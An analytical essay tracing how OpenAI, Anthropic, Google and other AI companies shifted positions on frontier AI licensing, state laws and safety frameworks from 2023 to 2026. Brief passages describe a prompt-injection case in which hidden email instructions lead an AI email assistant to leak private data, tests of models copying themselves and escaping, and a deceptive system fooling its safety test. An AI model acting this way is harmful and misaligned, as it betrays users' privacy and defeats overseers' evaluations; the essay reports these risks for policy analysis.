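Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which two or three reforms they would make. Altman proposed three, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. It would enforce safety standards based on dangerous-capability evaluations, such as testing whether a model can copy itself and escape. Independent experts would check whether each model met the standards.

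Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover such a vast technology, and Altman narrowed his proposal in reply. He wanted to require licences as developers approached artificial general intelligence, which he said might take a long time, rather than for existing capabilities. OpenAI could therefore oppose controls on the models of the time without contradicting him.

The other two witnesses disagreed with each other. Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the one for new medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as in elections, and no new agency. Axios (2023) singled out licensing as an issue on which OpenAI and IBM clearly differed. Senators from both parties, including Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, liked the idea of a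 federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Josh Hawley was more sceptical. He said that agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they are supposed to watch, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said that many industries tell Congress they favour rules and then dislike every actual rule, but he thought the willingness he heard that day was genuine (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*).

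Hawley also asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Altman preferred audits and safety standards that a model would have to pass before training. Kennedy followed up in writing, asking for a specific list of the tests a model must pass before release. Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, replied on 22 June by describing OpenAI's process. OpenAI sometimes set a numerical target, such as the share of harmful requests a model should refuse, and at other times judged whether its understanding of the risks had become stable enough. OpenAI therefore had no fixed list of tests for its own models, and a licensing agency set up that summer would have had very little to enforce.

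Six days after the hearing, Altman and two colleagues called for an international inspectorate, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They also suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. But they wanted to let companies and open-source projects build anything below a high threshold without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They thanked Jade Leung and Miles Brundage, who were about to publish on the same subject, and Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board.

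### The researchers' case for regulation

*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, came out on 6 July 2023, according to OpenAI's page for the paper. It defines frontier AI as foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. Anderljung and colleagues chose "could" because many of their precautions apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They didn't think any model then in use was that dangerous, but advised regulators to assume that the next generation might be.

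Anderljung and colleagues based their case on three problems:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** A model's overall performance improves smoothly as developers add compute, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, can appear quite suddenly. Users discover more after release, when they fine-tune a model or connect it to tools like a search engine.
- **Unsafe deployment.** Developers can't reliably stop a model from doing harm. Someone might send an email containing hidden instructions to a person who uses an AI email assistant, and the assistant might then pass on that person's private data.
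- **Proliferation.** The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people can misuse one than can build one. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them online.

These problems make each other worse. If a developer misses a dangerous ability and then releases the weights, criminals may have that ability before anyone knows it exists. A regulator who looks only at how hospitals or banks use AI would miss those criminals. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted rules for the whole life of a model, starting with its development.

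"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed three building blocks. The first was a process for writing safety standards that would involve academics and consumer representatives as well as companies. The second was to let regulators see what developers were doing, through registration, reports, audits and whistleblower protection. The third was a way to make developers comply. Companies might certify themselves, or a supervisory authority might publicly name and fine those that broke the rules. A licence is stricter than either because the government can refuse it before any harm occurs.

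A company could need a licence to deploy a model or to develop one. A deployment licence would resemble the approval of a new medicine, which a company must test properly before selling. A development licence would be more unusual. Anderljung and colleagues thought it might be needed because thieves can steal a model before its release, and because a company may use a powerful model internally without releasing it. They found precedents in experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before testing, and in American laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs, which must register and accept inspections. To get a development licence, a company might have to show that it could protect the model from theft and had assessed the risks before training began.

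They also sketched how the results of a risk assessment could determine what a developer was allowed to do:

| Result of the assessment | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Severe risk very unlikely | Releases the model without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | Releases it and watches it closely, perhaps for 12 months |
| Severe risks, but some safe uses | Releases it with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers |
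| Severe risks that safeguards can't contain | Keeps it secure, doesn't release it and considers deleting it |

Anderljung and colleagues thought licences were warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures seemed inadequate. In their view, licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. The standards a licence would enforce were also still primitive, and regulating too early might entrench bad ones. They presented licensing as an option for later and put more weight on preparing for it, by developing tests and hiring government staff who understood the technology.

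### The same four industries

OpenAI had already published part of this argument. On 12 June 2023, 24 days before the paper came out, it submitted its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that was collecting views on how to hold AI developers accountable. The last part of the comment supports registration and licensing, and much of that part closely resembles the paper.

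| Subject | OpenAI, 12 June | Anderljung and colleagues, 6 July |
|---|---|---|
| Where licences are common | "safety-critical and other high-risk contexts" | "safety-critical and other high-risk industries" |
| Examples | Air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing, banking | The same four, in the same order |
| The danger | "sufficiently dangerous capabilities to pose significant risks to public safety" | "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety" |
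| Which models to cover | Those likely to be more capable than models already shown to be safe | As one option, those more capable than models known to lack dangerous abilities |

Altman used the sentence about the four industries twice more in his answers to senators, two weeks before the paper appeared.

This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because someone looking for examples of licensing could just as well have chosen medicine, law, broadcasting or firearms. Both texts also separate regulated from unregulated models in an unusual way, by comparing them with the best model already known to be safe. One text must draw on the other, or both on a common draft. A common draft is plausible, because Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI were among the paper's main authors.

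The match is strong evidence that OpenAI's policy staff and the researchers were working together, but weak evidence that outsiders persuaded the company of anything, because it doesn't establish who wrote the sentence first. OpenAI published it first, but a long paper with 24 authors must have existed in draft for some time. The paper cites references for each of the four industries, so OpenAI may have shortened a sentence written for the paper, but the researchers could equally have added references to a sentence from OpenAI. Even if the paper's draft came first, an OpenAI employee may have written that passage.

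Researchers also borrowed from the labs. In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues cite statements at the May hearing alongside a call for "a licensing regime" from Jason Matheny of RAND. The footnote shows less independent support than it may appear to, because the witness who asked the senators for a licensing agency ran the company that employed two of the paper's main authors.

OpenAI wrote that it supported developing licensing requirements for future generations of the most capable models, whereas Anderljung and colleagues only considered them. It suggested licences to create such models, the more intrusive of the two kinds. It also suggested that licensing rules for computing providers could help with enforcement. Anderljung made a similar point in his online reply to the critic who found the paper timid, writing that cloud companies might have to check whether a customer buying a lot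 of compute had the relevant licence.

Still, OpenAI had committed itself to little, leaving open who would issue the licences, how to define the models and what a developer would have to prove. Ten days later, in his answers to the senators, Altman left out the suggestion about computing providers and added a concern that smaller firms might face unnecessary regulation.

### What Anthropic asked for

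Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, submitted to the same agency, mainly asked for registration of large training runs. Before starting one, a developer would confidentially tell its own government the size and type of the model, the compute it would use, when training should finish, the safety plan, and how staff would monitor the run and stop it if necessary. Anthropic thought 10²⁶ operations was a plausible threshold for the time being, and Anderljung and colleagues used the same number. The figure was evidently already circulating among the labs, so the match is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

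Under a registration requirement, a developer can go ahead once it has given notice. But Anthropic also wanted the government to require outside red teaming before the release of advanced systems. If a model exceeded a risk threshold and its safeguards weren't good enough, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators, who could review the case before release. For the most dangerous models, this is close to a deployment licence. The main difference is that ordinary releases wouldn't need approval.

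Anthropic and OpenAI also disagreed about how to decide which models to regulate. OpenAI called the use of unusually large computing resources a promising basis for extra requirements. Anthropic wanted to use compute only as a stopgap, because the thresholds quickly become outdated. It wanted regulators to test models directly for abilities such as designing weapons or launching cyberattacks. The small but very capable Claude models of 2026 have made Anthropic's argument look stronger.

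### Objections and replies

The first critics complained that there was hardly a proposal to assess. In the week of the hearing, Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* noted that little work seemed to have gone into how licensing would function. Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar at the University of Colorado, told the newsletter that she was "a little perplexed" by Altman's idea. The paper published in July addressed some of these complaints, but by design it left open which agency would be responsible and exactly which models would need a licence.

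Understanding AI also raised a constitutional problem. American courts are very hostile to laws that require permission to speak, so they would probably strike down a requirement to have a licence to generate political speech with AI. This objection is serious for one item on Anderljung and colleagues' list of dangerous abilities, producing highly persuasive disinformation, but much weaker for tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

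The newsletter also pointed out that a deceptive system might fool its safety test, and that a model safe by itself could become dangerous as part of a larger system. Anderljung and colleagues shared these worries and didn't think a single test before release was enough. They suggested repeating a lighter assessment about every three months and before large updates. They also wanted developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly, which is possible only if they haven't published its weights.

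The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (June 2023). They argued that the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling, so more people would be able to build one without a licence, some of them in countries that didn't require one. Licensing would also make everyone dependent on a few companies' models, so a single flaw could affect a huge number of products. They preferred to strengthen society's defences against particular harms.

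Anderljung and colleagues conceded part of this in advance. They wrote that their scheme assumed frontier models would keep requiring large resources, and that if millions of people could build such models, governments should put more effort into regulating their use and defending against attacks. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether that assumption holds, and the evidence in 2026 is still mixed. Training has become much more efficient, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but only a few companies can build the best models at any one time. Licensing could still delay a dangerous ability and give defenders time to prepare.

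Jeremy Howard, who had been undecided about withholding GPT-2, firmly opposed licensing. Anderljung and colleagues had thanked him for his feedback, and he responded to their paper that July in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Howard compared a foundation model to a general-purpose computer, which people can use for almost anything, so a model's developer can't guarantee that nobody will ever misuse it. A regulator who insisted on such a guarantee would have to keep the full model from the public and let only licensed companies and governments have it. If the technology was as powerful as Anderljung and colleagues feared, these few would gain enormous power over everyone else. Howard wanted governments to regulate what people do with AI instead.

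Anderljung and colleagues had themselves warned of both dangers, that licences could concentrate power in the licensed companies and that narrow political interests or authoritarian governments could abuse the power to restrict AI. Their proposed remedies included subsidies for smaller developers, competition enforcement and wide access to low-risk models. They also called open-source AI an important public good and suggested holding back only models that might be dangerous, just as security researchers keep a flaw secret until the company has fixed it.

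This comparison doesn't fully answer Howard. A software company can usually fix a flaw within weeks, after which secrecy serves no purpose, but nobody knows how long it would take to make a dangerous model safe to publish. A restriction meant to be temporary might never end, and the government and the licensed companies would decide when to lift it. But Howard's approach gives the authorities no way to stop a release until someone has used the model to cause harm. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to act earlier because some harms would be too large to repair afterwards.

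### California's SB 1047

The labs' position faced its first big test in California, where State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire outside auditors, and they could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The state could sue developers who broke these rules. Early versions also created a state office to oversee frontier models, but Wiener dropped this in August. No version required developers to wait for permission, so the bill was much weaker than what OpenAI had asked for the year before.

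OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener that August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it now that a bill had been proposed.

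The charge of inconsistency is only partly fair. In 2023 OpenAI had addressed Congress and a federal agency, and a company can reasonably want one national law rather than fifty state laws. But in August 2024 Congress was not close to passing a national law, so OpenAI's preference for federal rules meant, in practice, no binding rules for the time being.

In July, Anthropic said it would support the bill if Wiener changed it. It asked him to remove the new office and focus on punishing companies after a catastrophe rather than policing them beforehand. Wiener made many of these changes, which weakened the bill, and Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Anthropic had moved away from its own 2023 position, under which regulators would have stepped in before a dangerous model came out.

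Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### From licensing to pre-emption

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration its proposals for a national AI plan. It asked for federal policy to override state AI laws (pre-emption). In return, companies would work with the federal government through a voluntary partnership. Two years earlier OpenAI had wanted a licensing system that let the government refuse permission.

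Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Fortune (2025) described largely friendly and deferential lawmakers at a hearing about beating China, where Altman stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow America down. The Washington Post reported that, when he was asked about requiring companies to get government approval to release powerful AI, he said it would be disastrous for the country's lead.

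Altman was rejecting the kind of federal control he had proposed in 2023, which goes beyond preferring federal to state law. His best defence is that he had told Hirono he wanted licences for systems approaching general intelligence, and he could say that nobody had built one yet. Anderljung and colleagues had based the need for licences on evidence that models might cause large-scale harm, and by that test the case for them was growing stronger. Two weeks after the hearing, Anthropic adopted its stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons. In July OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent.

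The House of Representatives passed a bill that May with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Amodei opposed the ban in *The New York Times* as too blunt, because it would stop states from acting without creating a federal law to replace theirs. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban.

A week later, Anthropic published its own alternative, a proposal for a transparency law. The largest developers would have to publish a safety framework and a summary of their tests, certify that they were following the framework, and protect whistleblowers. Lying about compliance would be illegal. The proposal was much more modest than Anthropic's 2023 filing. It dropped compulsory red teaming by outsiders and gave the government no power to decide whether a model was released. A developer with a poor framework could comply by publishing it and following it.

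### The state transparency laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act follow roughly this model, and both laboratories ended up accepting them.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rules (2023) | Supported licences | Asked for registration and compulsory red teaming |
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Opposed | Thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs, after amendments |
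| Overriding state laws (2025) | Asked for it | Opposed a ten-year ban with no federal standard |
| SB 53 (2025) | Asked for exemptions, then accepted it | Endorsed it before it passed |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Supported the final version | Had early doubts, then supported the final version |

While legislators were considering SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Newsom suggesting that California treat a company as compliant if it had already signed the European code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. After the signing, OpenAI welcomed the possibility of aligning the law with federal rules.

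New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised it as too broad and worried that large fines for technical violations might hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill much closer to California's law, then signed it in December. Both labs then expressed support and repeated that they wanted a federal law.

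The labs supported a bill most readily once it no longer let anyone stop a release. Both companies were already publishing safety frameworks and test results, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly made existing practice a legal requirement. That has some value, because a company can no longer quietly abandon the practice. But neither law gives a regulator the power that Altman described to Kennedy.

### Release controls in 2026

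The Trump administration had come to office opposed to this sort of regulation. But in June 2026 the president signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used its powers over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic couldn't restore them until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

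Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, examined these events that October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* and concluded that the United States now had licensing in practice. A company that expects the government to block a release has good reason to ask for permission first, whatever the executive order calls the arrangement.

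The new controls include only some of what Anderljung and colleagues thought necessary. Early access to models gives the government visibility, and export law lets it enforce its decisions, but there are no public safety standards. Under the kind of licensing they described, a developer would know in advance which tests its model had to pass and could challenge a refusal that ignored them. The Information reported that in early November 2026 the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or for some other reason. Anderljung and colleagues warned about this kind of discretion when they discussed the abuse of government power.

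Anthropic has meanwhile become more willing to give governments formal authority. According to the headline of Constantin's report on the federal framework it proposed in June 2026, Anthropic wanted governments to be able to block dangerous deployments. That is closer to OpenAI's 2023 position than anything Anthropic had asked for in the years between. Amodei explained that stronger measures had earlier seemed politically impossible. This fits the record reasonably well, since Anthropic had asked for a way to halt dangerous deployments in its 2023 filing. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic had also experienced government control without clear rules, and a law with published standards might suit it better.

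OpenAI signed the voluntary White House accord in 2023. The accord included internal controls and outside audits, both of which a licence might also have required.

### Where OpenAI's request came from

The matching text is the best evidence of shared authorship for any of the five proposals. Anthropic and the evaluation researchers used the same dollar figure, but *Frontier AI Regulation* and OpenAI shared a sentence, a list and a way of deciding which models to cover. Leung and O'Keefe were also in a position to contribute to both texts, since they had ties to OpenAI and the Oxford institutes. OpenAI came closest to crediting the researchers for its position when it thanked Leung and Brundage in May 2023.

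Altman asked for licences seven weeks before the paper appeared, and he had wanted regulation for much longer. In a 2015 blog post, he argued that governments should regulate the development of machine intelligence greater than humans'. At the hearing, according to Tech Policy Press, Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier warning that such intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Altman had thanked Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, among others, for reading drafts of his posts on the subject. So people around effective altruism were in contact with him about it before OpenAI existed, but he was already inclined to agree with them. The researchers of 2023 probably supplied the details and wording of a request that he would have made in some form anyway.

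The idea also had other sources. As OpenAI pointed out, governments have long licensed dangerous industries, and Marcus made a similar proposal at the same hearing by analogy with medicines. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to favour licences.

Leung left OpenAI in 2023 and Brundage in October 2024, and by March 2025 the company was asking for a voluntary partnership instead of licensing. This is some further evidence that the researchers had been the main source of its support for licensing, since that support faded after they left. But in the meantime Donald Trump had returned to the White House and revoked his predecessor's order on AI, and OpenAI had many more competitors than in 2023. Any of these changes could have led the company to drop the request even if the researchers had stayed.

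## Did companies without effective altruist ties take the same positions?

Companies without effective altruist ties took the same positions on some of the proposals. Most large Western developers, including several with no well-known staff from FHI or GovAI, now sell access to their best models through an interface and have a written framework for testing dangerous capabilities. Microsoft, like OpenAI, called for AI licensing in 2023, while Google, which employed some of the governance researchers, argued against a new regulator. Large promises to share AI wealth have come mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic.

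Some companies that did not employ these researchers also took up their ideas, but companies did not all do so at about the same time. The researchers' influence is therefore less certain than if only their own labs had adopted the ideas, because commerce, law or imitation could also explain the spread. Those explanations would be more convincing if every company had moved at once, so the order in which companies moved is useful evidence of how much the researchers mattered.

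| Company | Best models only through an interface | Capability tests with thresholds | Reports on large training runs | Licences | Profit sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since the GPT-3 API (2020) | Preparedness Framework (December 2023) | Supported registration, NTIA filing (June 2023) | Asked for them, Senate testimony (May 2023) | Profit cap (2019–2025) |
| Anthropic | Yes, since the first Claude (2023) | Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) | Asked for them, NTIA filing (June 2023) | Power to block releases, federal proposal (June 2026) | Public Benefit Fund (October 2026) |
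| Google | Yes, since PaLM (2023) | Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) | – | Opposed a new regulator, NTIA filing (June 2023) | – |
| Microsoft | Yes, Azure OpenAI Service | Frontier framework (February 2025) | Asked for them, blueprint (May 2023) | Asked for them, blueprint (May 2023) | – |
| Meta | No, published Llama weights (2023–2025) | Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | – | – | – |
| Amazon | Yes, through its cloud (2023) | Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) | – | – | – |
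| xAI | Newest models only; published older Grok weights | Draft (February 2025), final version without the draft's thresholds (August 2025) | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | Some; published many Qwen weights | No published framework | – | – | – |
| Moonshot | No, published Kimi K2 weights (July 2025) | – | – | – | – |

A dash means that the company has no widely known commitment or request of that kind.

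The White House began pressing the companies in May 2023, when President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those four companies and Amazon had already launched or announced hosted AI services by then, so White House pressure can't have prompted those services. All the safety frameworks came after the meeting, as did the requests for licences and for reports on training runs. OpenAI capped its investors' profits in 2019 without any government asking it to.

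### Microsoft's blueprint

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) came out on 25 May, nine days after Sam Altman's Senate testimony. It endorsed his call for licences and a new regulator, and was much more specific. Under its proposal, developers would need a licence to train or deploy a "highly capable" model. They would also have to give notice of large training runs, look for dangerous abilities, have their own staff and outside experts test the model before release, and pass several checkpoints along the way.

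Data centres that ran such models would need licences too. Their operators would have to know who their customers were, as banks do, and might report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. Microsoft suggested using a compute threshold at first to decide which models to cover, then soon replacing it with one based on capabilities, because better algorithms would make compute a poor guide.

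Much of this also appears in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Anderljung and colleagues published six weeks later. Microsoft was outside the effective altruist network, but it had close ties to OpenAI. It had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI developed GPT-4, and it sold access to the model through its cloud. The blueprint cites the Alignment Research Center's tests of GPT-4 and Claude, and refers to OpenAI's "important forthcoming contributions on these topics". *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, one of whom worked at Microsoft. The company may have got much of its position from OpenAI, directly or through a draft of that paper.

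Microsoft had other reasons for its position. It described the blueprint as partly a response to the White House's call for commitments. It also already ran some of the world's largest data centres, so it would have found a data-centre licence easier to get than most companies. Still, it kept to its position for some months, and repeated the request in its June filing to the NTIA, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA's Call For Accountability*. In September, Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) backed a plan from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley for licences under an independent oversight body.

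### Google's two voices

Google disagreed. In its own NTIA filing that June, it recommended a "hub-and-spoke" system, in which a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would guide the agencies that already regulate each industry. It did not want a department of AI, the term used in the headline of the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?*. Competition Policy International's *Google and OpenAI Disagree on Government Oversight of AI* reported the reasoning of Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, who argued that AI would affect so many sectors that each needed a regulator who understood it. A month later, Google and IBM told the White House that they opposed a single AI "super regulator", according to MeriTalk.

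Allan Dafoe and Toby Shevlane worked at Google DeepMind, and two of its employees co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, which came out about three weeks after Google's filing. So employing the researchers did not lead Google to ask for what they were discussing. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as one can get, since the lab and Google's policy office have the same owner and commercial interests. The lab wrote a safety framework the following year, while the policy office opposed a new agency. The researchers may have had more success with the framework because it leaves Google in charge of its own decisions.

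Google's view has since shifted a little. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to rely on existing regulations and to override state rules on frontier AI. In June 2026 Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a specialised body for frontier models. The body would promote safety standards and verify that companies had security practices and incident response plans before they released a model publicly. The paper mentions Google DeepMind's work as something to build on. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, described the body as independent, industry-backed and under federal oversight, with voluntary audits.

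DeepMind's staff may have helped change Google's position. But the white paper appeared 13 days after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and an industry-backed body must have looked attractive by comparison.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The biggest step in spreading dangerous-capability tests beyond the labs that had started them came on 21 July 2023, when seven companies signed the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023): Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

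The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the commitments. The companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders test major new models for several dangers, including help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the capacity to "self-replicate". Self-replication is an odd thing for Amazon or Meta to have promised to test for. The Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 for it a few months earlier, and Shevlane and colleagues had included it in their list of dangerous abilities in May. The idea probably came from that work and reached the commitments through either the labs or the officials who drafted the text. This is the best textual evidence that the research affected companies with few connections to it.

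However, the commitments were easy to sign because they covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company behind its rivals had therefore promised nothing about the models it was likely to release next. Ee and O'Brien thought this explicit focus on frontier models was notable in their GovAI post, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the scope for the second group of signatories to models more powerful than the best one each company had already made.

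The companies also promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights. Meta had published the weights of Llama 2 three days before it signed, and the wording allowed it to keep releasing model weights. The text did not require licences, reports on training runs or profit sharing. To get Amazon, Meta and OpenAI to sign the same commitments, the government had to leave out anything that any of them would have refused.

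### Frameworks at Meta, Amazon and xAI

A rule about how to act on a model's test results is a stronger commitment than a promise to test it. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote such rules in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025, the deadline they had accepted at Seoul. The three labs with the closest links to the researchers were therefore 9 to 17 months ahead of the others.

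Legal duties can't explain that lead, because the laws on safety frameworks came later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with European rules and voluntary frameworks, found that the state laws that passed were the modest ones that matched existing industry practice. Government pressure explains the later frameworks better than it explains Anthropic's. The White House commitments, which Anthropic signed two months before it published its policy, did not include a promise to stop at a fixed threshold. The British government recommended setting thresholds in advance and preparing to pause, but only in October 2023, a month after Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's framework came out that December, so the British advice may have influenced it.

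Meta's framework starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as an AI system breaking into a well-protected company network without human help, and works backwards to the abilities a model would need to cause them. Although Meta is known for releasing model weights openly, it promised not to release any model that it rated as high risk and to stop developing any that it rated as critical.

Meta was much less willing to accept outside oversight. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and refused to sign the European code of practice in July 2025. Later that year it set up political committees to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recommended that Meta establish a way to audit its framework.

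xAI went backwards. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In between, xAI had released Grok 4, whose scores on cyberattack tests were above the draft's thresholds. It also released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although it had committed itself to sharing its evaluations. xAI had an adviser from the AI safety world, Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had received grants from Open Philanthropy. Having such an adviser evidently wasn't enough.

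### Chinese developers

Stelling and colleagues noted that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, did sign, but the Future of Life Institute had found no published framework from it by the summer of 2026. This is some evidence that signing alone doesn't lead a company to publish a framework when nobody in its home country is pressing for one.

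The institute found some safety work at these companies, including Z.ai's ways to respond to incidents and to limit the risks of using its own models internally. It also considered Alibaba more open than its peers about how often its models misbehave. But it attributed the companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation. Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment and registration for public AI services that could influence opinion. This requirement is closer to a licence than anything in American statute, and it grew out of China's existing internet controls. It mainly concerns the content a model may produce, whereas Anderljung and colleagues were worried about weapons and loss of control.

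Moonshot is harder to judge because neither Stelling and colleagues nor the Future of Life Institute assessed it. It gave up the control that structured access is meant to preserve when it published the weights of Kimi K2. Alibaba published many of its Qwen models but offered Qwen3-Max, its largest in 2025, only as a service. The wish to charge for its best model could explain that choice without any concern about safe access.

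### What the independent scores show

Several groups have tried to measure how much companies have done. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched each company's public documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had met them. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

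Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the texts of 12 safety frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields like aviation and nuclear power. They marked companies down for phrases such as "we may consider". The Future of Life Institute asked seven reviewers to grade nine companies from A to F, using 37 indicators, four of which concern frameworks.

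| Company | White House commitments, Wang and colleagues | Framework text, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | D |
| Alibaba | – | – | D- |
| DeepSeek | – | – | F |

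Anthropic and OpenAI did best on all three. But Google DeepMind, which had GovAI's founder on its staff, scored about the same as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon for the text of its framework. It scored lower than G42, an Emirati company that got 24% and had SaferAI's help writing its framework. Cohere came last with 8%, even though the head of its research arm had co-signed *Frontier AI Regulation*. Cohere left self-replicating AI out of its framework because it considered the studies of that risk immature.

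SaferAI's average framework score is 29% for the three labs with the closest ties to effective altruism and 16% for the other nine companies. Anthropic and OpenAI account for nearly all of the difference. Even these two did poorly by SaferAI's standards. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Anthropic's and Microsoft's scores on the White House commitments differ by only two items out of 30. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body, was a better predictor of a high score. Its six members at the time averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members are also some of the richest companies and have the most advanced models, so the forum itself may have had little effect on their scores.

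OpenAI and Anthropic did differ from the other companies on two items. Only they gave public evidence of testing for all the dangers the White House had listed, and only they had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. These items are also the closest to what Shevlane and colleagues had recommended. If the researchers had an influence, it seems to have been in making these two labs more thorough about measures that many companies had accepted in principle.

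These scores depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. A company that does careful work in private will score low, and one that publishes a good policy but ignores it may score high. The scorers are also partly connected to the field. Stelling and colleagues note that many of their criteria match practices that experts endorsed in GovAI's 2023 survey, and one of the Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers, Robert Trager, also works for GovAI. A lab that followed GovAI's advice would probably do well on both sets of scores. Wang and colleagues' results are more useful here because they used the government's list, and the leading companies differ less on that list.

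### How separate were these companies?

The comparison works only if the researchers had no influence on the companies without ties, but they could reach most of these companies through the governments they advised. Ben Buchanan, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, had come from CSET. Jade Leung joined what became Britain's AI Security Institute before the summits at which companies made their pledges. Paul Christiano, who designed the framework behind Anthropic's policy, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. When Amazon or Meta wrote a framework because governments had asked for one, the request may have come partly from this research, so government pressure isn't necessarily a separate explanation.

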